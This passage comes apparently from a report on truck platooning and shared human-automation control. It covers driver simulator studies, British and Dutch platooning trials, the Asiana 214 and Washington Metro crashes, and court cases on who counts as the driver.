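Researchers have put ordinary people in a similar emergency in the US Federal Highway Administration's car simulator. It came at the end of the first experiment in the series, in which drivers with CACC turned more often to radios and phones. Everyone was travelling at 70 miles an hour, 1.1 seconds behind the car in front, in a lane separated from the rest of the road by barriers. After about 35 miles, a vehicle sped down a ramp, cut in ahead of the leading car and overturned. The cars in between hid the crash, so participants could react only to what those cars did or to signals from their own car.

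The leading car braked as hard as a car can, at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²). A tenth of a second later, cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) began braking at 0.4 g and sounded four beeps, and their drivers had to supply the remaining braking. Five of the 11 people who controlled their own speed hit the car ahead, compared with one of the 13 who had CACC. That driver never braked and drove through three of the cars ahead.

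Both groups reached for the brake about equally quickly, so Inman and colleagues credited the difference mainly to the automatic braking, which slowed the car while the driver was still reacting. But the comparison was unfair because the manual drivers had no alarm, the brake lights on the car ahead came on nearly two seconds late, and the gap display may have distracted them.

Another group of 12 drivers faced a failure of the system itself. The car beeped to signal that it had lost both its radio link and its view of the car ahead, and the drivers had to take over control of the speed as the cars in front slowed to 55 miles an hour. None of them crashed, but the test was gentle, because at those speeds a car that carried on at 70 would have needed about six seconds to reach the one ahead. People can evidently take over when they are warned and have several seconds to respond. Those conditions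 are much easier than a silent failure at 19 metres.

The third experiment separated the effects of the alarm and the braking. Inman and colleagues divided 112 new participants into four groups of 28, who all faced the same hidden crash after about 20 minutes. One group had ordinary ACC, which slowed the car at only 0.2 g. The other three had CACC with the alarm, 0.4 g braking, or both. Average response times come from a summary of the series by Inman and colleagues and are measured from the moment the leading car braked. The latest useful response is calculated from the speeds and braking rates in the experiment, assuming that drivers brake at a full 1 g as soon as they respond.

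| Equipment | Average response | Latest useful response | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, no alarm | 2.4 s | 2.2 s | 15 of 28 |
| Alarm only | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 15 of 28 |
| Automatic braking only | 3.0 s | 3.7 s | 14 of 28 |
| Alarm and automatic braking | 2.6 s | 3.7 s | 4 of 28 |

Only the group with both an alarm and automatic braking did significantly better than the group with ACC. Drivers with only the alarm responded fastest, but on average still slightly too late. Automatic braking roughly doubled the time available, but drivers who had it without an alarm took much of that extra time to respond. Three of them never responded and are excluded from the average. The calculated time limits are also optimistic because drivers take time to press the pedal fully, so a response after three seconds may well have been too late in practice.

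Inman and colleagues guess that drivers who felt the car braking firmly trusted it to stop in time, while the weaker braking of ACC was easier to recognise as inadequate. This fits the behaviour of the test-track drivers who watched their car run into an obstacle because they expected it to stop. When a car does some of the braking, drivers can fail to notice that they still need to intervene.

Everyone in this experiment steered, so reserved steering can't explain why the crash rate ranged from 14 per cent to 54 per cent. The rate varied with the car's braking and warnings. None of these experiments compared people who steered with people who didn't.

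The drivers still made a real difference. Automatic braking at 0.4 g could not have stopped the car in time, and without the driver's help it would have hit the car ahead at about 30 miles an hour. The 24 people in the best-equipped group who avoided a crash did so by adding to the automatic braking, but they needed that braking to give them more time and a warning to prompt them to act.

Balk, Jackson and Philips (2017) tested shorter gaps in the last experiment of the series, reported in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study: Experiment 4*. At a gap of 0.6 seconds, 35 of 44 people crashed, and at 1.1 seconds, 30 of 49 did. The cars braked at 0.4 g, with an exaggerated engine noise as a cue but apparently no alarm, so the result at 1.1 seconds is much like the earlier group's with automatic braking only.

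People adapted to the shorter gap. When another car merged in front of them early in the drive, those following at 0.6 seconds were more likely to hold a foot over the brake. In the emergency they also pressed the brake about two seconds sooner than the others, but this was not enough to make up for the shorter distance.

Drivers' preferred following distance made no measurable difference to whether they crashed, so a fleet could not solve the problem by picking drivers who like to follow closely. The researchers concluded that drivers need clear alerts when they have to take over, and that without these alerts CACC might not make roads safer.

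### From cars to trucks

The simulated cars could brake at 1 g, far harder than the trucks in the British trial. This difference doesn't change the gap needed to avoid a collision if the following vehicle brakes as hard as the one ahead, but trucks often brake unequally. A full truck behind an empty one may need much more room to stop, and air brakes take longer to engage than a car's. An attentive driver can't correct either problem by reacting sooner.

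The simulator experiments also provide almost no evidence about swerving. Participants in the first experiment had to keep correcting faulty steering, and barriers limited the room to escape in every experiment. A simulated car doesn't have a trailer that may roll over or swing out. Studies with truck drivers would have to include those dangers before anyone could count steering as a backup for the brakes.

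Whether truck drivers would respond sooner is less clear. They are professionals, and they may be more alert 19 metres behind a trailer than a volunteer is 34 metres behind a simulated car. But months of platooning may also make them more complacent than a volunteer after 20 minutes, and the trailer hides the traffic that could have given them a few seconds' notice.

The response times are measured from when the leading car braked, out of the driver's sight, and the car directly in front slowed only moderately for the first second. A driver right behind a hard-braking truck would have a stronger cue and might well respond sooner. The 1.5 seconds in the worked example is therefore not unreasonable, but these experiments give no reason to think that most people would respond faster, let alone in 0.8 seconds.

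### Three trucks on the M5 and M6

HelmUK tested platooning on British motorways, mainly in 2021. Three DAF trucks covered more than 12,000 miles between Avonmouth and Stafford. On some days they drove as a platoon, and on others they mostly used ordinary adaptive cruise control at about twice the platooning gap. The organisers wanted a platooning gap of 0.5 seconds but settled on 0.8 because braking performance varied too much between trucks for the shorter gap to be safe.

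The system, rather than a human, set the gap between trucks. It estimated each truck's braking ability from its load, and would have lengthened the gap to as much as 1.4 seconds for a full truck behind an empty one. The organisers avoided this by putting the heaviest truck in front. In an emergency, the main system could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, using the radio link and a separate radar. If the main system had a fault, a backup with its own radar could brake at up to 4 metres per second squared.

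That backup might give a driver who could not prevent a crash alone enough time to do so. Suppose the lead truck brakes at 6 metres per second squared and only the backup works in the truck behind. Even if the backup starts at once, the truck behind needs 23 metres more than the lead truck to stop, and it has only 19. But the driver now has a little over three seconds to press the pedal fully, compared with 0.8 seconds without the backup. If the backup starts half a second late, the driver has about 1.5 seconds.

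National Highways concluded that platooning was at least as safe as driving with ACC, provided that someone controls the risks at junctions. The system kept a steadier distance than drivers did. The trucks never came within 0.8 seconds of each other in platoon mode, but sometimes did on the comparison days. Safety staff reviewed more than 4,000 events flagged by cameras, sensors and drivers, and escalated only four.

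These results are weak evidence of whether the drivers could have corrected a braking failure. The trial tested normal driving, and nobody disabled the automatic brakes on the motorway to see what the drivers would do. On platooning days the trucks spent only 37 per cent of their driving time in formation, usually for two or three minutes at a stretch. The drivers were also specialists who were used to prototypes.

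A Dutch trial has the same limitation. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 days of driving between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam by two trucks using ACC and CACC, with trained safety drivers on board. There were no near misses, which is reassuring about how the system behaves when it works, but 20 days is far too short to show how often it fails.

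### Braking when nothing is wrong

The British trucks had the opposite braking problem from the one in the worked example. Their cooperative emergency braking sometimes came on without a clear need. In about half of the activations, the system was working as intended. Most of the doubtful ones followed a lane change and did no harm, but two involved harsh braking that could have led a vehicle behind to run into the platoon. The organisers had already paused the road tests once, early on, to examine such events and decided that they did not put following traffic in immediate danger.

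A driver who steers can do very little about unwanted automatic braking. By the time they have worked out that the road ahead is clear, the truck has slowed sharply, which endangers people behind it. Less sensitive braking will cause fewer of these events but miss more real emergencies. National Highways wants manufacturers to reduce the unwanted activations before they sell such a system.

HelmUK's drivers also had help with steering, which matters in weighing the results. They had to steer throughout, but a lane-keeping system corrected the truck if it was about to cross a line, unless the driver turned the wheel against it. National Highways expected close following to make some swerving crashes worse, because drivers would see less and have less warning. But it judged that lane keeping would probably more than make up for this by preventing trucks from running off the road, a benefit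 trucks would get whether or not they platooned.

### Why the platoon broke up at nine junctions in ten

Cars joining a motorway need a space to move into, and three trucks 19 metres apart don't leave one. The organisers assessed the 60 junctions on the route, counting both directions and the entrances to service areas, to decide where the platoon could stay together. They ruled out 45 by calculating how much a joining car would have to slow down, and another nine because of poor sight lines, complicated layouts and similar problems. The drivers had to break up the platoon before all but the remaining six.

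The organisers considered letting drivers decide at each junction whether to open the gap, but rejected this because, at most junctions, a driver would recognise the need too late. On a typical run, the second truck slowed by about 5 kilometres an hour to drop back. At that rate, it takes nearly 14 seconds to add 19 metres to the gap, and the truck covers about 300 metres in that time. A driver who first notices a car on the slip road when it is alongside cannot open the gap smoothly.

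So a driver's power to override was a poor safeguard even when nothing had failed and the hazard was visible. Identifying unsuitable junctions on a map in advance did work. National Highways would like future systems to widen the gap automatically before those junctions, so that safety doesn't depend on drivers remembering the procedure.

### What a longer gap would cost

The obvious response is to drive further apart. Engineers in the European ENSEMBLE project, which brought together trucks from several manufacturers, did this for the mode in which the driver stays responsible for the driving. The trucks are still linked by radio, but they keep a longer gap than a platoon designed to save as much fuel as possible. National Highways also recommended using the technology only at gaps no shorter than the minimum that ordinary ACC allows, about 1.4 seconds. At that gap, it expected safety benefits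 and no added risk at junctions.

A gap of 1.4 seconds is about 33 metres at 53 miles an hour. In the worked example, a driver with a delay of 1.5 seconds would hit the trailer at about 12 miles an hour, and a slightly quicker driver would stop in time. A driver who took 2.4 seconds, the average for the ACC group in the simulator, would need a gap of 57 metres to avoid a collision. A longer gap therefore makes the driver a plausible but not dependable backup for a braking failure, and the truck still needs automatic emergency braking.

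Drivers can't be relied on to choose such a gap themselves, because a gap they find comfortable may be too short for them to correct a failure. Shladover, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning*, had nine truck drivers try gaps between 0.6 and 1.5 seconds on Californian freeways while they steered and the system controlled the speed. Most preferred the middle settings, but a sizeable group liked 0.6 seconds best. At 53 miles an hour that is 14 metres, less than half the distance a 1.5-second delay requires.

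Estimates of how much more fuel trucks use at longer gaps differ widely. In track tests at 65 miles an hour, Shladover and colleagues found that three trucks together used about 6 per cent less fuel at a gap of 0.6 seconds and about 5 per cent less at 1.5 seconds. If that holds on the road, operators could give drivers more than twice the time and keep most of the saving.

With junctions included, platooning British trucks saved an estimated 0.5 per cent more fuel than trucks using ACC 1.6 seconds apart, and National Highways found no evidence that even this was more than chance. An operator on a busy motorway would therefore lose very little by keeping the longer gap. The loss would be greater in the hypothetical case of uninterrupted platooning. ACC saved 2.9 per cent compared with driving alone, and uninterrupted platooning at 0.8 seconds would have saved a further 4.1 per cent, so doubling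 the gap would lose more than half the total saving.

### Alarms and displays

An alarm can help the driver react sooner, but something has to detect the failure first. Detection is easy when the radio link fails, or when the system reaches its braking limit, as in the American experiments. A fault in the software that decides when to brake may not trigger an alarm unless a separate sensor is checking the gap. A sensor good enough for that could also be used to apply the brakes, as in the British backup.

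The best reason to leave some of the braking to the driver is the risk that the system will brake hard unnecessarily. A system could brake moderately at the first sign of trouble, sound an alarm, and let the driver decide whether to brake harder. This is close to the combination that did best in the third American experiment. It still depends on a gap long enough for the driver to decide, and Inman and colleagues did not test it at the short gaps that save the most fuel.

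Displays have a weaker record. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, tested a display with 50 people in a moving simulator. The simulated car followed 10 metres behind another at 80 kilometres an hour, a gap of 0.45 seconds. The display showed whether the two were linked and how far apart they were, and an alarm sounded when the gap became too short. At some point the lead vehicle braked, the link broke, and the participant had to respond. Each participant made three drives with the display and three without.

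Without the display, people took over unnecessarily 80 per cent more often before the emergency. But the display made no significant difference to how quickly they braked or how often they crashed. They had no automatic braking once the link broke, so the result agrees with the American finding that an alarm alone doesn't prevent crashes.

Participants hit the vehicle ahead more often with the display (56 of 145 drives) than without it (32 of 148). But once Hager and colleagues allowed for differences between people and for the order of the drives, chance could explain the gap. They cite an earlier truck-simulator study by Friedrichs, Ostendorp and Lüdtke, which found that displays did reduce crashes, although its simulator didn't move.

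The count may have been higher because the display reassured drivers and kept them at 10 metres. Many of the interventions were drivers dropping back because 10 metres felt too close, and those who had done so had more room when the lead vehicle braked. Hager and colleagues treat fewer interventions as an improvement because each one disturbs the platoon, but a regulator who accepts that measure should also check how close drivers are when the link breaks.

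## The same division of control in aircraft and trains

Pilots and train operators shared their work with automation long before truck platoons existed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has reconstructed two crashes in which the automation stopped performing its function and the people on board did not compensate in time. The pilot of a Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco in 2013 flew the descent by hand and expected the aircraft to maintain its speed automatically, much as a platoon driver steers while the system controls the gap. On a Washington Metro train in 2009, the automation did all the driving while the operator watched with an emergency brake within reach.

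### Asiana Flight 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 reached San Francisco from Seoul on 6 July 2013, in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was retraining on the 777 and had flown it for 33.5 hours. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role, and a relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The radio signal that shows pilots the correct angle of descent was out of service. The pilot had never landed a 777 without it outside a simulator, and felt stressed about doing so, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

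*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) follows the NTSB's account of how the crew responded when the aircraft drifted too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". But he had already set 3,000 feet as the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, began to add power. He switched off the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

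Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and no longer controls speed. The cockpit display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots noticed.

The table combines Lacagnina's figures with those in NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of investigators' slides, and the timings in AIN's *Asiana 214*.

| Point in the descent | Airspeed | What happened |
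|---|---|---|
| 500 feet up | 137 knots, the target | The engines were idling and the aircraft was sinking too fast |
| 219 feet up | About 130 knots | Lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was well below the correct path |
| 11 seconds before impact | 120 knots | A low-speed alert sounded |
| 7 seconds before impact, about 90 feet up | 110 to 114 knots | The instructor called "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward |
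| 39 feet up | 103 knots | The control column shook to warn of a stall; the engines were at about half speed |

The aircraft then struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed only because it was slowing down past it. Asiana's rules still required the crew to abandon the landing, because the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute and the engines were turning at less than half the speed they needed. A few seconds later the instructor said "It's low", which could have meant the speed or the height. The pilot apparently thought he meant the height and pulled the nose up. With the engines idling, that slowed the aircraft further, so the pilot made the fault worse by using the control he did have.

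He told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working". He was counting on a function that adds power when the speed falls too low, but it was not available in HOLD, as an NTSB investigator explained to the Flight Safety Foundation. Other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the system in similar ways. Research cited by the NTSB found that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

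The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching one back on. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both had been off at the same moment, but on this flight they never were.

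NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the crew's errors as the probable cause: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring the speed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. The board attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It listed the automation's complexity, and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) reports that Boeing disputed that complexity had contributed.

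### The collision near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009 a Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to the equipment that reports train locations to the control system.

Metro's track consists of electrically separate sections. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. As long as the signal arrives, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied and slows or stops the trains behind. A broken wire also stops the signal, and that kind of fault is safe because the system again treats the section as occupied.

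The fault at Fort Totten made an occupied section of track appear empty. Five days before the accident, workers had replaced a component in that section, and technicians had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. At the higher power, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through the equipment racks to the receiver, which registered it as the real signal. From then on, the system missed almost every train that crossed the section.

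This did no harm while trains kept moving. A train that the system can't detect receives no speed command and automatically brakes, but most trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. On the day of the crash, one train entered the section at about 25 miles an hour, although the system allowed 45, because its operator was driving by hand and had been slowing for a train ahead. The train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section, where the system couldn't detect it.

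The train behind was running automatically. At 4:56:41 p.m. its authorised speed dropped from 55 miles an hour to zero, and it stopped about 20 seconds later. A passenger remembered the operator announcing another train ahead. The operator had probably inferred this from the stop, because she couldn't see the other train from there. At 4:57:20 the authorised speed returned to 55 and the train pulled away. It hit the stationary train less than 50 seconds later, at an estimated 49 miles an hour.

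A curve and a fence hid the stationary train at first. In tests, investigators could see part of it from 1,180 feet away and all of it only from 470 feet. They calculated that if the operator had applied the emergency brake as soon as the whole train came into view, she would still have hit it at about 24 miles an hour. If she had braked three seconds later, she would have hit it at 44. Investigators found the brake button pressed down and skid marks on the rails, so she did apply the brake, but the train had no data recorder and they couldn't establish when. If the estimated impact speed of 49 miles an hour is right, she braked very late.

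NTSB concluded, correctly, that she did not have enough time once the train was in full view, but she could see part of it earlier. The board's two braking figures imply that her train needed just under 600 feet to stop from 55 miles an hour. At that speed, it took about seven seconds to get from 1,180 feet to the last point where she could have braked in time. An operator who realised at once what she was seeing could have stopped. But she would have had to work out, from part of a train on a bend, that it was stationary and that her own train would not slow down as it always had before.

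The board identified the causes as faulty circuit equipment and the transit authority's failure to make sure that staff used a better circuit test, which it had developed after two near-collisions in 2005. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test.

### Knowledge, time, control and authority

By the four-part test for reserved control, the trouble in both crashes began with knowledge, though for different reasons.

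The 777's instruments correctly showed the falling speed and the change to HOLD, but the pilots missed both. The Metro operator's console would have shown an authorised speed of 55 miles an hour, which was wrong, because the faulty circuit had also supplied that number. Closer attention to the instruments would have saved the aircraft but not the train. In a platoon, the driver's display may likewise look normal when the brakes fail if it takes its information from the same radio link or sensor as they do.

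The pilots had far more time than the train operator. Their speed stayed below the target for 28 seconds, according to Informa Markets, a trade publisher. They noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, about seven seconds later at their rate of descent. After the low-speed alert, the instructor took about four seconds to move the levers, longer than drivers in the American road simulator took on average to respond to a braking car. The engines then took several more seconds to build up power.

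Both the pilots and the train operator had a control that could have corrected the failure. The thrust levers worked, and tests on the undamaged cars of the moving train found that their brakes worked too. But the levers could help only a pilot who knew that the automation had stopped moving them, and the pilot was busy with the control column, which could not fix the speed. In much the same way, a driver's steering cannot fix the speed of a following truck when its brakes fail.

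The Asiana crew also had all the authority they needed. After the board's hearing, its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that "even in highly automated aircraft, the human must be the boss", according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. These pilots were in charge throughout, but they lacked an accurate idea of what the aircraft was doing.

One Metro rule gave train operators "ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety, while another required them to run trains in automatic mode. The operator of the stationary train relied on the first rule to drive by hand, because he didn't trust the automation to stop in the right place at platforms. Metro had removed him from service three times in August 2008 for doing so. The NTSB agreed with Metro that the first rule was meant only for unusual circumstances. So the operator of the moving train was allowed to press the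 emergency brake but not to choose her speed in normal operation.

Control of the speed might have mattered more than control of the emergency brake. The operator who drove by hand went slowly because he expected to have to stop. If the second operator had been driving, she might well have done the same, since she believed there was a train just ahead. By the board's braking figures, a train at 25 miles an hour can stop in about 120 feet, and she would have seen the whole stationary train from 470 feet away. This is speculation about one person in one incident, but it suggests that a continuous task can be a better safeguard than an emergency button if the task includes controlling the speed.

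### What changed afterwards

After the collision, Metro ordered operators to drive every train by hand until it could be sure of the control system, and they were still doing so when the NTSB reported in 2010. Operators became more useful because they could slow down for a bend they couldn't see around. But the unrepaired detection system still set the maximum speed, so an operator who accelerated to a false limit of 55 mph would have been little safer than the automation.

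A technician with the right test could have found the fault days earlier, before any operator had to react to it. The control centre's computers generated about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and those from the faulty section cleared without anyone having to respond. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to spot the danger. Three weeks after the crash, it urged Metro to check continuously for trains that disappear from the system and to alert staff automatically. Metro began working with its software supplier on a more accurate way to distinguish real losses of detection from false alarms.

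After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB wanted pilots to understand the automation better and to practise flying without it. Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they were down to 1,000 feet. The board thought that with more manual flying in his training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This agrees with Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use. The board's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to have its pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights, and to tell them to switch off both flight directors on a visual approach if they were not following them. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

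A separate *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have Boeing show 777 pilots when the autothrottle does not protect them from low speed. Platoon developers could copy this cheaply by using a track or simulator to let drivers experience the situations in which the system will not brake.

The board also wanted a better alert. The existing one was designed to prevent stalls in cruising flight, so it did not account for how close the aircraft was to the ground or how long the engines would take to respond. Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), written by a panel that included manufacturers, pilots and regulators, proposed requiring new designs to warn the crew when speed, height and thrust together are too low for a safe landing, early enough for them to recover. The FAA's advisory committee accepted the proposal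 unanimously. Of all these measures, this one would do most for the person at the controls, who would learn of the problem while there was still time to correct it. But it would not apply to aircraft already flying, and the panel produced it more than seven years after the crash.

Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports that the NTSB, instead of relying on pilots alone, also recommended that Boeing develop and evaluate changes to automatically keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum. There is strong support for this in the board's finding, quoted by Informa Markets, that the autothrottle's low-speed function would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact if it had been available. That is 13 seconds before the instructor did.

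### How far the comparison reaches

Three trained pilots were watching the 777's approach, and a following truck has one driver, so it would be optimistic to expect the driver to monitor better than they did. But the truck is much simpler to understand, with far fewer modes than the 777, and its driver is not usually arriving somewhere unfamiliar after travelling overnight. Fatigue and inexperience contributed to the Asiana crash, so it is not enough evidence on its own that controlling one thing by hand makes people neglect another. The Metro collision provides no evidence on this question, because the operator wasn't controlling anything until she braked.

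How quickly a failure develops also limits what platoon designers can borrow. An earlier alert could have helped a crew that had half a minute to respond, and it could help a truck driver whose brakes are slowly fading on a descent. It would do little for a driver whose brakes fail suddenly at a platoon's short following distance.

Accident investigations also leave out most of the times people coped. Lacagnina quotes an industry figure that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing, so the decision to continue at 500 feet was normal, and such decisions rarely end in a crash. We can't tell from these reports how often a pilot has checked the speed, found the autothrottle in HOLD and pushed the levers forward. Airlines could estimate this from their flight recorders, and platoon operators could collect similar data by logging every time a driver brakes before the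 system does.

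## How courts decide who is driving when control is split

A court hearing a traffic case often has to decide first whether a particular person was driving, whereas an accident investigator can name several causes without deciding who was in charge. In *Backseat Driving*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2012) thought the driver of an automated vehicle might be nobody, a person, a company or some combination, depending on the context. A following truck in a platoon looks like an easier case because someone is steering it. Courts have also dealt with people sharing a vehicle's controls since at least the 1950s.

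### Drivers, operators and towed cars

American traffic codes usually define a driver as someone who drives a vehicle or is in "actual physical control" of it. The second part can cover people whose vehicles aren't moving, such as a drunk person at the wheel of a parked car with its engine running. Rhode Island's legislature removed the phrase from its drink-driving section in 1982. The Rhode Island Supreme Court later held that a drunk man whose vehicle was idling had not been driving or operating it, as the court recounts in *State v. Luke P. Peters* (2017).

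Florida's statutory definition of "driver" also covers a person "steering a vehicle being towed by a motor vehicle". Someone who steers a broken-down car on a tow rope is therefore a driver in Florida, even though the person in the vehicle ahead controls the speed.

The driver of a following truck does much the same job, but either side could use the comparison. A prosecutor could point out that the legislature treated someone who only steers as a driver. A defence lawyer could reply that the legislature needed a special clause because steering alone would not otherwise be enough, and that a radio link differs from a tow rope. That reply would probably fail, because a platoon driver has a brake pedal and can end the platoon, and Florida's definition of platooning refers to the person who keeps the steering as "the vehicle's driver".

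"Operator" often means nearly the same as "driver". Florida's definition leaves out the word "drives" and covers anyone in actual physical control of a motor vehicle or steering a towed one. Rhode Island's judges read the state's definitions as creating two kinds of operator, one who drives and one who has physical control, so the operator and the driver can be different people. Rhode Island's definition of "operator", like the one Michigan used in the 1970s, excludes a "chauffeur", an old term for someone paid to drive. Under those codes, a truck driver could therefore be a driver without being an operator, so a lawyer has to check which word the relevant section uses.

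Whether a court treats someone as the driver can determine whether they needed a licence and insurance, and whether they can be guilty of drink-driving or of driving on a revoked licence. In a civil claim, it can determine whose carelessness counts against whom.

### One on the wheel, one on the pedals

The closest human equivalent to a platoon truck is the car in *In re Queen T* (1993), a California Court of Appeal case. One night in 1991, a young man in Santa Ana agreed to drive a friend home but didn't know where she lived. The girl in the front passenger seat did, so she steered from there while he worked the accelerator and brakes. She turned left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle, seriously injuring both people on it. She and the young man both showed signs of intoxication.

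A juvenile court found that she had driven under the influence and caused injury. She appealed, arguing that she had only steered and that the young man in the driver's seat could start or stop the car at will and override anything she did.

The appeal judges held that steering made her a driver, even though she couldn't work the pedals. Courts in other states had already held that a person who lets a car coast without the engine is driving it. The judges added that her decision to turn put the car in the motorcycle's way. In a footnote, they left open whether the young man was also a driver and said they did not mean to excuse his part in a "childish, moronic stunt".

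Her steering caused that crash. Under the court's reasoning, she would still have been a driver if she had steered perfectly and he had failed to brake for a red light, but nothing in the opinion would make her responsible for his failure.

The Michigan Court of Appeals considered a failure to brake in *Flager v. Associated Truck Lines, Inc* (1974). Two girls were riding a motor scooter apparently built for one. Patricia LaFond stood at the front and controlled the steering and throttle. Vickie Flager, who was 15, sat behind her and worked the brake, which Patricia couldn't reach. The scooter had no muffler, so they could hardly hear each other. They came to the end of an alley too fast to turn, either because Vickie didn't hear Patricia tell her to brake or because the brake failed. The scooter ran into the road and hit a truck, and Vickie was killed.

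Her estate sued the trucking company. The trial judge told the jury that Vickie had been an operator of the scooter. He ruled that if either girl had been negligent, the estate could recover nothing unless the truck driver had been negligent afterwards. The jury found for the company.

The appeal court agreed that both girls were operators. Each had agreed to take some physical control, and without either of them "an essential control function could not be performed". The majority separately held that the girls were in a joint enterprise, so one girl's negligence counted against the other. A joint enterprise required a shared interest in using the vehicle, common responsibility for using it carelessly, and a driver acting as the other person's agent. The third judge agreed with the result only because he saw no evidence that the truck driver had done anything wrong.

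Vickie controlled only the brake, so *Flager* shows that a person can be an operator without steering. But the judges called the facts "extremely unique" and declined to say what happens when two people struggle for the controls in an emergency. Other courts had disagreed on that question.

In *Peters*, a Rhode Island case, a back-seat passenger who had been drinking leaped forward during an argument on the highway, seized the wheel and turned it. The car rolled over and injured two people. The trial judge dismissed the driving charges because tugging on a wheel was not driving. The Rhode Island Supreme Court restored them, including one of driving on a revoked licence. It held that the passenger had become an operator by forcibly changing the direction of a moving car, and cited similar decisions from six other states. The ruling only allowed the prosecution to continue, but it shows that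 turning the wheel for a moment, without touching a pedal, can be enough to make someone an operator.

### English and Scottish cases

English judges accepted in 1952 that a car can have two drivers. In *Langman v Valentine*, a car's owner was teaching a woman to drive. He sat beside her with one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the handbrake, while she steered and used the accelerator and footbrake. The magistrates decided that he was the driver. Lord Goddard thought they should have called him "a driver", because one person may control the starting and another the stopping, and both may steer. The High Court quotes his judgment in *DPP v Janman* (2004).

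Four years later, in *Evans v Walkden*, a father sat beside his 15-year-old son, who was at the wheel. The father could reach the steering wheel, the brake and clutch pedals, the gear lever and the ignition key, so he could have taken control at any moment, but he hadn't. The court held that only the son was driving, according to Oldridge (1973) in *Drivers and roads (1)*, a column for the haulage trade.

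The power to override someone else's driving is therefore not driving in itself, but English law treats people in the father's position as "in charge" of the car, and it is an offence to be in charge while over the alcohol limit. In *Janman*, a man who had been drinking was supervising his partner, a learner. He argued that she drove so well that he was unlikely ever to have to take over. The High Court held that he was in charge and that her skill was no defence, because supervisors are required precisely in case they have to step in. A drunk supervisor of a very reliable automated truck could expect a similar ruling.

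Steering alone has not always counted as driving in Britain. In 1946, English judges decided that a man steering a towed vehicle wasn't driving it. *What is driving*, in Commercial Motor, reports that a later court doubted this decision because the judges had treated him as merely a steersman and "ignored his responsibility for the use of the brakes". By 1980 a court had convicted a disqualified driver for steering a towed car. *Definitions*, a chapter of a Bloomsbury Professional textbook on Scottish road traffic law, concludes that a driver usually has the driving seat or the steering wheel and has something to do with the vehicle's propulsion. A boy who released the handbrake of a milk float on a hill but never touched the steering was not driving.

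These differences matter little for a platoon. The person in the driving seat steers, can brake and can switch the system off, and so has far more control than the girl in Santa Ana. Any of these courts would very probably call that person a driver.

### When the other driver is a machine

The father in *Evans* was not driving because he was not actually controlling the car. In 1969 a New Jersey motorist tried a similar argument about his car's speed, which a machine was controlling.

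In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving, and is "no less responsible" if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. Radar had caught Milton Packin doing 69 miles an hour in a 50 zone. He testified that he had collected his car that morning after a repair to the cruise control, set it to 50, and not looked at the speedometer again until the car "took off". He argued that he hadn't been driving, since the device was controlling the speed, and that he had never intended to speed. The court rejected the second argument as well, because speeding did not require intent.

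Packin relied on a Minnesota case in which a man's brakes failed without warning and he went through a flashing red light. The New Jersey judges thought that case was different because the man had no chance to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake".

Police in Kansas charged Keith Baker with driving at 77 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that pressing the "off" and "coast" buttons and tapping the brakes had not worked immediately. The trial court refused to hear the evidence and convicted him. It ordered him to pay $10 and costs, but suspended the sentence while he appealed.

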